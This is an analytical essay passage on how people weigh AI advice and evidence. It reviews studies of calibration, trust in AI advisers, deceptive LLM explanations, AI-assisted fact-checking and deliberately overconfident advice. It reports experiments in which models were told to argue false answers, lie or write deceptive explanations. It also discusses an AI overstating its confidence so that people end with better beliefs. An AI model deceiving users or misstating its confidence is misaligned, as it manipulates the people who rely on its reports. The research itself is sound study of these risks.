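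The discrimination losses may be overestimated, because Guo and colleagues' main calculation in effect lets the ideal decision maker learn the right answers from the experiment's own data. When every case is different, nobody knows how well she could actually do. They report that a more cautious calculation, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

### Calibrated confidence that a reviewer can't use

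An AI's confidence score should help with discrimination, since it is meant to show which outputs deserve trust. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even a perfectly calibrated score may not be enough. If the score is calibrated, 20% of all the changes with a score of 20% are flawed, but that share may differ between the changes that worry the reviewer and those that don't.

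An invented set of 200 changes shows what can go wrong:

| AI's score | Reviewer's own impression | Changes | Flawed changes | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not worried | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| 10% | Worried | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20% | Not worried | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 20% | Worried | 80 | 16 | 20% |

The AI's score is perfectly calibrated and the reviewer's worry is also informative, but her worry means different things at different scores. If she is worried when the AI gives 20%, she is usually reacting to the same suspicious pattern that raised the score. If she is still worried when it gives 10%, she has often seen something the AI missed.

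With her 30% threshold, she should reject only the changes that worry her and have the lower score. Hardly anyone would find that policy, because it requires treating a higher score from the AI as a reason to approve. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a sensible person follows a monotone policy, meaning that she never approves a change she would have rejected at a lower score or with less worry of her own. If an approved flaw does 7 units of harm and a rejected sound change does 3, the best monotone policy here is to approve everything, which results in 210 units of harm, compared with 180 under the best policy overall.

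They prove that in infinitely many situations of this kind, every monotone policy is suboptimal. The problem can arise even if the AI's score is the exact probability given everything the AI can see, because the person sees things the AI does not. It cannot arise in Kong and colleagues' model, because the ideal weights on the two totals are never negative there.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the remedy human alignment. A score is aligned with a person's confidence if the true chance of a flaw never falls when the score, her confidence or both go up. They prove that some monotone policy is then optimal, or close to optimal if the alignment is only approximate. One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the score separately at each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would need to get the reviewer's impression first. It could then give 60% instead of 10% for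 the ten worrying changes it had underrated.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the theory against existing data. The data covered four tasks and 471 people, who gave their confidence in an answer before and after seeing an AI's confidence in it. On average, people moved further towards an answer the more confident the AI was in it, as a monotone policy requires. The AI's confidence was almost perfectly aligned with theirs on only one task, recognising American cities in photographs. That was the only task on which people with AI help outperformed the AI alone.

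Comparing four tasks can't establish that alignment made the difference. In dating paintings, for instance, the AI was much better than unaided participants, so those who received its advice may have failed to match it because they gave the advice too little weight. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez themselves urge caution about the conclusion until an experiment varies alignment within a single task.

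## Experiments on whether trust follows accuracy

A reviewer can give an AI's report its proper weight only if her trust in the AI reflects how often it is right. The favourable theorems about honest evidence assume that trust matches accuracy in this way, but the simulated hearers who judged sources by agreement often trusted the wrong ones. Experiments can test how real people learn whom to trust.

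Pilditch, Madsen and Custers (2019), in *False prophets and Cassandra's curse*, describe two main ways a hearer can tell whether a report is true. She can rely on the source's credibility or test the report against her own evidence. In Greek myth, Cassandra foretold the future correctly but nobody believed her. A speaker in her position can persuade only hearers who test what she tells them, and those who can't test it have only her credibility to go on.

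People respond to a source's credibility when they have information about it. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* examined how people learn from feedback of varying credibility and found that more credible feedback had a greater effect on participants' choices. People find it harder to work out a source's credibility for themselves.

### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people learn about an AI adviser from experience. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool. Participants then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for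 up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie.

The first four conversations established the adviser's record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a mixed one twice and an unhelpful one never. The fifth conversation was about a question on which the participant had little confidence. The adviser always argued against the participant's original answer and was right about half the time.

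In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates saw the right answer after each conversation. The helpful adviser persuaded participants on the fifth question 95% of the time, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. The second experiment, with 128 undergraduates, did not show them the right answers. The three advisers persuaded them 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, so the advisers' records made no detectable difference.

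Even participants who saw the answers trusted the unhelpful adviser too much. Suppose a hearer starts with the weights f(x) = 2x from the simulations, which give a perceived reliability of 0.67. By Bayes' rule, four right answers out of four should raise this to 0.86, and four wrong ones should lower it to 0.29. She should then count the unhelpful adviser's word as evidence for the opposite answer, and change her mind only if its arguments were strong enough to outweigh that. (This benchmark is a new calculation.)

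Participants who saw the answers could tell that the unhelpful adviser was usually wrong, but not why. On seven-point scales, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9). The logical models of announcements predict that a hearer who suspects a lie will react differently from one who suspects a mistake, but these participants apparently had little evidence for telling the two apart.

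### Talking people out of a right answer

Success rates in the second experiment were near 90%, which left little room for a good record to help, so Jones and colleagues made persuasion harder in the third. For each participant, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to see the right answers along the way or not, and to have conversations with the adviser or just read a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

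| Form of advice | Right answers shown? | After a helpful record | After an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Among participants who did not see the right answers, the unhelpful adviser did slightly better in conversation than the helpful one, though the difference could easily be chance. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the record. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published statistics, puts the odds of success after a helpful record between a quarter and 1.6 times the odds after an unhelpful one. For participants who saw the answers, the estimate was about twelve times the odds after an unhelpful record.

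The adviser's record also mattered for hints when participants saw the answers. Participants may have learned how often the adviser's answer was right, a form of perceived reliability (q), without developing personal trust through conversation. Conversation made the adviser more persuasive overall, but on the main measure Jones and colleagues found no clear sign that it made the record matter more.

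### What people could have learned without the answers

Some people in earlier experiments learned about their advisers without seeing the right answers. Jones and colleagues discuss a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which participants guessed the dates of historical events and received estimates from advisers. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously ignorant, and one who says 1778 is probably worth listening to. A choice between two answers reveals much less about how much an adviser knows.

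In a study by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), participants came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement is a useful sign of an adviser's accuracy if the participants' own opinions are usually right. Jones and colleagues made it uninformative by choosing two questions that each participant had answered confidently and correctly, and two that they had answered confidently and wrongly. A helpful adviser agreed with the two right answers and disagreed with the two wrong ones, while an unhelpful adviser did the reverse, so both agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice.

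A Bayesian who saw only the advisers' answers couldn't have told the two apart either, so trusting them equally wasn't in itself a mistake. But a hearer who was certain of her own four answers and whose trust started at 0.67 should have ended at 0.57 with either adviser, because both had contradicted her on half the questions. Surprisingly, participants in the second experiment showed no such loss of trust and were about as easy to persuade at the end as at the beginning. The rule that simulated hearers used to learn trust from agreement therefore seems to describe the participants poorly, perhaps because they often took a disagreement as a correction of their own mistake.

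Participants could also judge the advisers by the quality of their arguments. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, the helpful adviser won 83% of its disagreements and the unhelpful one only 53%. Participants also rated the helpful adviser as wrong less often. Yet on the fifth question they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to reject a particular claim but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Spotting a few false claims doesn't necessarily make people more careful about the claims they can't check.

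### Human advisers and AI advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for assigned answers. The 263 people receiving advice were US adults recruited online, and all saw the right answers. After four correct recommendations, GPT-5 won 90% of disagreements on the fifth question, compared with 55% after a mixed record. Human advisers won 51% after four correct recommendations and 45% after a mixed record, a difference that could be due to chance.

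A perfect record therefore helped the human advisers little, if at all. Many of them didn't know why the answer they were defending was right. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Their bad reasons may have kept them from getting credit for their right answers, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

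The AI's advantage probably wasn't due to the label "AI". Jones and colleagues called both the AI and the human advisers "an advisor", and about half of the participants with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI. These participants were persuaded about as often as the others. The AI also won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record, while humans won 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls when people see errors. They found at most weak evidence that a good record raises it further.

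### When the truth has an advantage

If arguments for true claims are more convincing than arguments for false ones, people could be safe from a bad adviser even without learning to distrust it. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements with the AI in which its record did not indicate whether it was right. The AI won 81% of the disagreements in which it argued for the truth and 71% of those in which it argued for a falsehood.

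The advantage depended on how confident participants were at the start. At 50% confidence, it was about 1 percentage point, according to the study's statistical model. At 90% confidence, the AI talked people out of a wrong answer 77% of the time and out of a right one 60% of the time, an advantage of 17 points. Nearly all of the change occurred because confidence made people who were right much harder to mislead, while it had little effect on how easily the AI could correct people who were wrong.

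Hints showed no such advantage, so participants apparently needed an argument they could examine. But participants were often wrong when they were confident. They gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were incorrect.

Part of the advantage may also come from the AI rather than from the truth. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up its assigned position, almost always when that position was false. When Jones and colleagues removed these cases, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence became stronger. A language model may also argue better for answers it would have given anyway. Human advisers offer some evidence against this explanation, because they defended true answers about equally well whether they had initially got the question right or wrong.

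### Deceptive and honest explanations

Explanations can also make false claims more persuasive. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Everyone received a mixture of honest and deceptive verdicts and learned only at the end that some were deceptive.

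Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and the difference can be explained more simply, without assuming that deception is more persuasive. If people start out mostly right, honest advice has less room to change their ratings. For example, a participant who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest verdict, but down by three after a deceptive one.

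The comparison between false verdicts with and without explanations is more informative, because the study randomly assigned who saw explanations. A deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines 0.32 points more than a false verdict alone did, and lowered belief in true headlines 0.72 points more. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict raised belief in false headlines less.

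Participants who reported more trust in AI followed its false verdicts more closely when these came without an explanation, but Danry and colleagues found no sign that trust changed the effect of adding an explanation. They measured trust after the task, so following the AI could also have influenced the trust ratings.

An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), adds that half of the explanations were deceptive. A hearer who knew this would have ignored the AI's verdicts. The paper also reports a separate, less reliable test with trivia. One trivia example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange, although flight recorders are orange.

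### Dialogues that corrected false beliefs

Honest evidence from an AI can change beliefs that people hold firmly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with a language model lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction lasted. The AI had no track record with these people, so an honest system doesn't always need to earn trust before it can persuade.

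The result fits Jones and colleagues' finding that the AI could usually still correct people who were confident in a wrong answer. But beliefs about their quiz questions were easier to change, because people seldom care much about the answer to a question about canoes, and Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for accuracy. Their AI also always disagreed with the participant on the last question, which left more room for change. Conversations with it moved confidence on that question by an average of 19 to 82 percentage points, depending on the experiment and the AI's record, compared with about 5 to 15 in typical studies of AI persuasion.

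Such studies provide little evidence about how much the effect depends on trust. Jones and colleagues note that these studies usually involve one short conversation with an unfamiliar AI, and that none had systematically varied the AI's actual or claimed accuracy. High initial trust would help an AI persuade people whether it was honestly correcting a conspiracy theory or dishonestly spreading one.

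### When nobody reveals the answer

Experimenters need the right answers to score the results, but they don't have to show participants those answers. Participants who never see them are in much the same position as someone asking an AI about a historical dispute or a career decision. The experiments by Jones and colleagues therefore show that people can keep following a bad adviser when no outcome reveals that the advice is bad, at least over five conversations in one sitting.

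How often this happens elsewhere depends on clues that the experiments removed or left out. Someone whose confident opinions are mostly right can judge an adviser partly by whether it agrees with her, and over months of use she may catch it in contradictions. But real outcomes often arrive late and have several possible causes, so a failed job application, for example, is weak evidence that the advice behind it was bad.

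Feedback on some questions can also lead people to misplace their trust on others. In the first experiment, an adviser that had been right four times out of four then persuaded participants of a false answer in 96% of cases, though there were only 24 cases. In the third, participants were more than three times as likely to accept a false claim from an adviser with the same perfect record as from one with a record of errors. Participants had learned correctly from the answers they saw, but the record didn't predict whether the adviser would be right on the last question. The same mistake would lead people to trust an AI that is accurate where they can check it and wrong where they can't.

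A code reviewer's own decisions also affect whether she learns if a tool's warnings were right. If she rejects a flagged change, nobody runs it, and she may never find out whether it had a flaw. If she approves it, she learns that the tool was right only if the flaw later causes trouble that someone traces back to the change. So if she follows an honest tool's warnings, she may see very little evidence that they were right.

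## Experiments on reviewers given AI evidence

A code reviewer who seldom finds out whether a tool's warnings were right has to judge each warning on the evidence that comes with it. If she approves a flawed change after a correct warning, she may have distrusted the tool, trusted it but not understood why the pattern it reported was dangerous, or not read the report. All three look like under-reliance, and any of them could explain why some ChatBench workers gave a wrong answer after GPT-4o had recommended the right one.

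Experiments can help show why an AI's evidence fails to change reviewers' beliefs. Paying reviewers for accuracy should help if they aren't trying hard enough. Showing them the AI's conclusion as well as its evidence should help if they trust the AI but can't work out the conclusion themselves, and should change little if they distrust the AI.

Help that makes people follow the AI more often raises their accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong. An overall average can hide both effects, so it is also important to analyze the two kinds of cases separately.

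All five studies discussed here recruited participants online. None observed professionals in a working review process, where reviewers know the subject and may use the same tool for months.

### Fact-checkers with different kinds of help

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

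The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained how the quotes related to each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence score was the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict.

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than people were. The main experiment focused on these sentences because an organisation that relied on the AI's confident verdicts would still want people to check the rest.

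Ten separate groups of about 72 people each rated the sentences. One group had no AI help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output:

- **Search results** were the AI's search queries and short extracts from the pages it found.
- **Evidence** was the AI's selection of word-for-word quotes from those pages.
- **Reasoning** was its explanation of how the quotes bore on each claim.
- **Judgment** was its verdict.
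- **Confidence** was its confidence score.
- **Debate** was a pair of full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

The table gives the raters' accuracy for most of the groups. The figures marked "about" are new estimates from the published averages and regression coefficients.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
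|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | About 72% | About 65% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Debate | About 69% | About 58% |
| Judgment and confidence | About 78% | About 53% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgment | 86% | About 45% |
| All of these and confidence | 84% | About 46% |

Search results alone and debate changed accuracy by only a few points whether the AI was right or wrong, and these changes could be due to chance. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%. Evidence with reasoning and a judgment helped most when the AI was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy was 69.8%, not significantly better than with no help.

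### Persuading when right and misleading when wrong

Seeing the AI's quoted evidence, reasoning and judgment moved raters towards its verdict about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Without help, raters gave the same verdict as the AI on 71% of the sentences it got right and about 39% of those it got wrong. With all three, these shares rose to 86% and about 55%. With the quotes alone, raters matched the AI more often when it was right (79%) and slightly less often when it was wrong (36%). The quotes helped raters find the right answer, while the reasoning and judgment mainly made them agree with the AI.

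Showing raters the AI's confidence score barely reduced this effect, even though the score never exceeded 62% on these sentences and the instructions described it as roughly the AI's chance of being right. A rater who is right 67% of the time should keep her own verdict when it conflicts with an independent verdict that is right 60% of the time. The written reasoning may have made weak verdicts seem more reliable than their scores indicated.

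The best form of help depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with evidence alone, adding the AI's reasoning and judgment gained about 7 points when the AI was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. If raters reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, the fuller output would work better than evidence alone only if the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. This fits a finding by Jain and colleagues that some other forms of help worked better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. On those sentences, though, the AI alone was more accurate than raters with any kind of help.

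The split between right and wrong cases depends only on the AI's final verdict. When the verdict was wrong, some quotes may still have been accurate and useful, which may be why showing them did no harm.

### Why raters missed correct verdicts

Raters who saw only the search results and evidence were wrong about 21% of the sentences that the AI got right. This fell to 14% when they also saw the AI's reasoning and judgment. Some raters apparently couldn't work out what the quotes implied, or didn't make the effort. Distrust of the AI can't explain the difference, because raters accepted its conclusion more often once they saw it. The remaining 14% could be due to distrust, especially as the instructions warned raters several times that the AI's output might be misleading.

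To test whether raters lacked motivation, Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. These raters took longer over each sentence. Without AI help, their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong was 67%, compared with 61% for raters without a bonus. But with the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgment, their estimated accuracy on these sentences was only about 40%. The bonus also didn't improve the results of raters who saw only the search results and evidence. Lack of effort therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, unless this bonus was too weak to correct it.

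The raters who saw only search results spent the longest on each sentence, so they probably weren't ignoring the results. They could also search the web themselves, so the AI's results may have added little to what they would have found anyway. The debate result is harder to interpret because raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest version, and the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides. Raters may have given up on the arguments or found them unconvincing.

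Practice changed the results. In a later round, many raters had more experience checking facts, and the raters' unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Kong and colleagues call it impairment when a person does better alone than with the AI.

Practice may also explain most of the apparent benefit of evidence in the study's most favourable result. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and a majority vote of human raters elsewhere. This method was right 89.3% of the time with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence. But the unassisted votes came from the first round, and the assisted votes came later, when some raters had already practised. In the final round, the same method was right 90.3% of the time without help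 and 90.5% with evidence.

### Questions that are hard for people and AI

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar benefits on 1,886 questions from nine existing tests, covering general knowledge, advanced science, long texts and the detection of deception. More than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered the questions. When one test that was too easy for the AI is excluded, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time.

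People had little room to improve on the AI, because the human majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Using the human answer where it seemed more reliable raised accuracy by 0.4 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

The AI's help had a larger effect on the questions where its confidence was lowest. One group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and had an accuracy of 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the AI. Seeing the two answers raised human accuracy by 17.4 points on questions where the AI's main answer was right, and by 5.3 points on the others, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

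Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but it differs from the case of the fact-checkers, whose accuracy fell when they saw a wrong judgment with reasoning. Here, people did no worse on average when the AI's main answer was wrong, perhaps because the second suggestion was sometimes right. The main answer was wrong on 62% of the questions, so the 5.3-point gain on those questions accounts for about a third of the overall improvement. If that gain is real, showing two answers helped people slightly when the AI's main answer was wrong.

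Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. On tedious tasks, some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it, which points to a lack of effort. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. But many of the questions required specialist knowledge that participants lacked, so failure to understand was probably also a major factor.

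Another group answered only parts of each question. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, gave the group those where its confidence was low, and combined the answers. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by nearly 42 points on one set of science questions. Each figure comes from a small number of questions.

Breaking the questions into smaller ones didn't help reviewers detect deception at all. In one example, they were supposed to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, but the smaller questions were about gardening, so they had no chance to give their opinion of the AI's behaviour. Someone who looked only at the final answers might wrongly conclude that the reviewers had been careless or too trusting.

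### Arguments for both answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people judging a chatbot's answers to questions outside their expertise. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered each question alone, discussed it with the older OpenAI model GPT-3.5, and answered again. The chatbot had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

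The conversations raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% that participants would have scored by always adopting the chatbot's original answer. They were right about 82% of the time when that answer was right and 38% when it was wrong. (These two figures are new calculations from the published totals.)

Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. They then moved less towards its original answer than the other participants, and were right more often when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found no matching drop in accuracy when the chatbot was right, but overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73%, versus 69% without the arguments). They hadn't planned to compare the groups on cases where the chatbot was wrong, so that result needs repeating.

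The result may conflict less with the fact-checking debate experiment than it seems to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Jain and colleagues compared debate against having no AI help and found no benefit when the AI was wrong. Recchia and colleagues compared two groups that both talked to the chatbot. Debate also looks protective for the fact-checkers if they are compared with those who saw a single argument and judgment, since their accuracy was about 58% instead of 45% when the AI was wrong. But they had much lower accuracy when the AI was right, about 69% instead of 86%.

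Participants overcame a wrong original answer 72 times. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. They had therefore understood enough to test its answers. Looking for contradictions would be much less useful with a chatbot that made consistent mistakes.

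In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. They suggest that people did well by answering what they already knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest, though the longer conversations may also have been about harder questions. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the advantage of combining people with chatbots should shrink as AI systems come to know more of what people know.

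### Research that made people surer of mistakes

In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers had much more time to check the AI's answers. Each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave their own view, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

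GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants scored 74% without the guidance and 73% with it. Ten other people who did the research without GPT-4 also averaged 73%. The guidance made participants move slightly less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, and made no significant difference to their accuracy when it was wrong. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

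On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The theorem on the expected posterior implies that evidence should, on average, make someone who weighs it correctly less confident of a false claim. So unless the increase was due to chance, the participants must have misjudged what they found.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Correlation neglect could also explain it. If GPT-4 had learned a mistake from misleading web pages, a participant who found similar pages might count them as independent support for its answer. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

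Lack of effort seems a less likely cause. Participants recorded their screens, and those in the second wave earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they answered correctly. Second-wave participants without the guidance still scored 74%, the same as in the first wave. Of the ten people who worked without GPT-4, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw its answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. This suggests that useful information was available online and that people differed greatly in their ability to find and interpret it, but ten people are too few to show that GPT-4's answers held anyone back.

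### Opening the evidence

People can weigh an AI's evidence only if they look at it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty and two documents that participants could click to open. The model was right about half of the claims. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's certainty, and a third saw neither.

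Participants accepted the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. Unlike in the fact-checking study, written explanations did not make people more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Every group saw the verdict and could open the documents, so the study doesn't show what explanations would do without the documents, or what people would have concluded without the verdict.

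Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Warren and colleagues discuss an earlier study that put the evidence behind links to other websites, where participants followed a link only 22–28% of the time. The difference suggests that some people who seem indifferent to evidence are put off by the effort of reaching it, although the two studies also used different tasks. Participants given no explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%) than those given one (55–57%), so people may partly rely on an explanation instead of reading the evidence.

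Participants didn't accept 26.6% of the correct verdicts, but not all of these cases clearly show under-reliance. Participants who didn't accept a verdict chose to do more research, and could then say either that the AI was wrong or that they needed more information. Someone who wanted more information might have distrusted the AI, found the documents unclear or sensibly wanted another source. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and participants complained that this made the documents hard to trust. A reader who recognises an AI's evidence as relevant may still not know whether to believe the documents.

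People who reported less trust in the AI also reported using the evidence more often. The correlation was modest (−0.29), and the researchers measured trust after the task, so it doesn't prove that distrust made people read more carefully. One participant did give distrust as a reason for checking the AI's claims. A reviewer with little trust in a tool may therefore still learn from it if her distrust leads her to read its evidence.

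### Errors that readers don't notice

An explanation can also leave out a step that the reader needs to judge it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied whether people notice such gaps in chain-of-thought explanations, where an AI sets out its reasoning step by step. Each of 800 people saw one picture and a description of a social situation, along with an AI's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the AI with similar judgments.

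The researchers began with sound explanations and added a single type of error to some of them. The AI's verdict matched the label in an existing dataset half of the time. The main results average over matching and non-matching verdicts, so they measure how people respond to flawed reasoning, not how accurate their verdicts were. Agreement and trust are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the AI |
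|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest errors to notice. Some readers may have thought a step was too obvious to state. Others may have filled the gap themselves without checking whether the missing step was true. A reader who does this treats a partial explanation as complete, as the code reviewer did when she took a true report about the payment code to mean that the whole change was probably sound.

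If a reader misses an error, it must be because they didn't understand the explanation or didn't put enough effort into reading it, not because they distrusted it. Detection rates stayed about the same when Park and colleagues excluded the fastest responses, so haste alone doesn't explain the missed errors, though a person can also read slowly without checking each step.

People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the AI almost as much as those who had read a sound explanation. Those who noticed one gave much lower ratings, and their trust averaged 1.99 instead of 3.12. Noticing an error may have reduced their trust, but people who disliked the verdict may also have looked harder for something wrong. The researchers couldn't assign people to notice errors, so they can't tell which came first.

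Confident wording in the explanations apparently made people less inclined to report errors, though it hardly changed their agreement or trust. People reported errors in 40.5% of explanations with confident wording, compared with 50.4% of those with cautious wording. These percentages appear to include sound explanations, so part of the difference could be a drop in false alarms.

AI systems had a similar weakness when Park and colleagues asked six models to check the same explanations. The models detected 30–68% of missing steps, compared with 70–94% of contradictions. Missing steps were also the most common error in explanations the models wrote. In a separate test of instructions, describing the possible types of error raised detection of missing steps from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. Instructions that focused on missing steps raised it to 90%, but the checker then reported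 errors in half of the sound explanations.

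## What an honest AI system can do when it is not believed

An AI system whose correct reports get too little weight could compensate by claiming more confidence than it has. Workers in the ChatBench study appeared to give a chatbot's evidence a little over a quarter of its proper weight, so a chatbot that exaggerated might have left them with more accurate beliefs, though it would have misled them about its own confidence.

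### Advice made overconfident on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants answered two-choice questions about paintings, photographs of American cities, possibly sarcastic comments and people's incomes. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

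Participants changed their response only about half of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used thousands of these responses to train two small neural networks, one to predict whether a person would react to the advice and one to predict by how much. They then looked for the way of displaying the advice that would lead to the best final answers. If A is the log-odds of the original advice, the displayed log-odds were

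$$\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(a|A|+c)$$

With a = 1 and c = 0, the display shows the original confidence. A larger a exaggerates the confidence, and c sets a minimum. At c = 1, the displayed confidence is never below 73%. The formula never changes the recommended answer. The best setting had a large c, so even weak advice was shown with fairly high confidence.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then randomly gave new participants either the original or the overconfident advice, with 50 people on each task. Overconfident advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, this advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

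The conditions favoured overconfidence. On every task the advice was more accurate than people working alone (90% against 64% on paintings), so anything that made people follow it more often was likely to help. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't catch the exaggeration. In the original design, participants were also told that the advice was about 80% accurate. If the later participants heard the same figure, part of the gain on paintings may have come from correcting that understatement. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users and say the method isn't ready for practical use.

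A year later, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proposed aligned confidence scores, which also adapt to the person but stay calibrated, so they involve no exaggeration.

### The arithmetic of overstatement

Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking a flaw is 50% likely and gives the system's reports a weight of β = 0.285, as the ChatBench workers seemed to. The system finds a 90% chance of a flaw, or odds of 9 to 1, and says so. Her odds become 9 to the power 0.285, or about 1.87 to 1, so she puts the chance of a flaw at 65%. To bring her to 90%, the system would have to claim odds of 9 to the power 1/0.285, which is about 2,230 to 1, or 99.96%.

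The table shows what the two messages do to different reviewers. (The calculations about reviewers in this section are new.)

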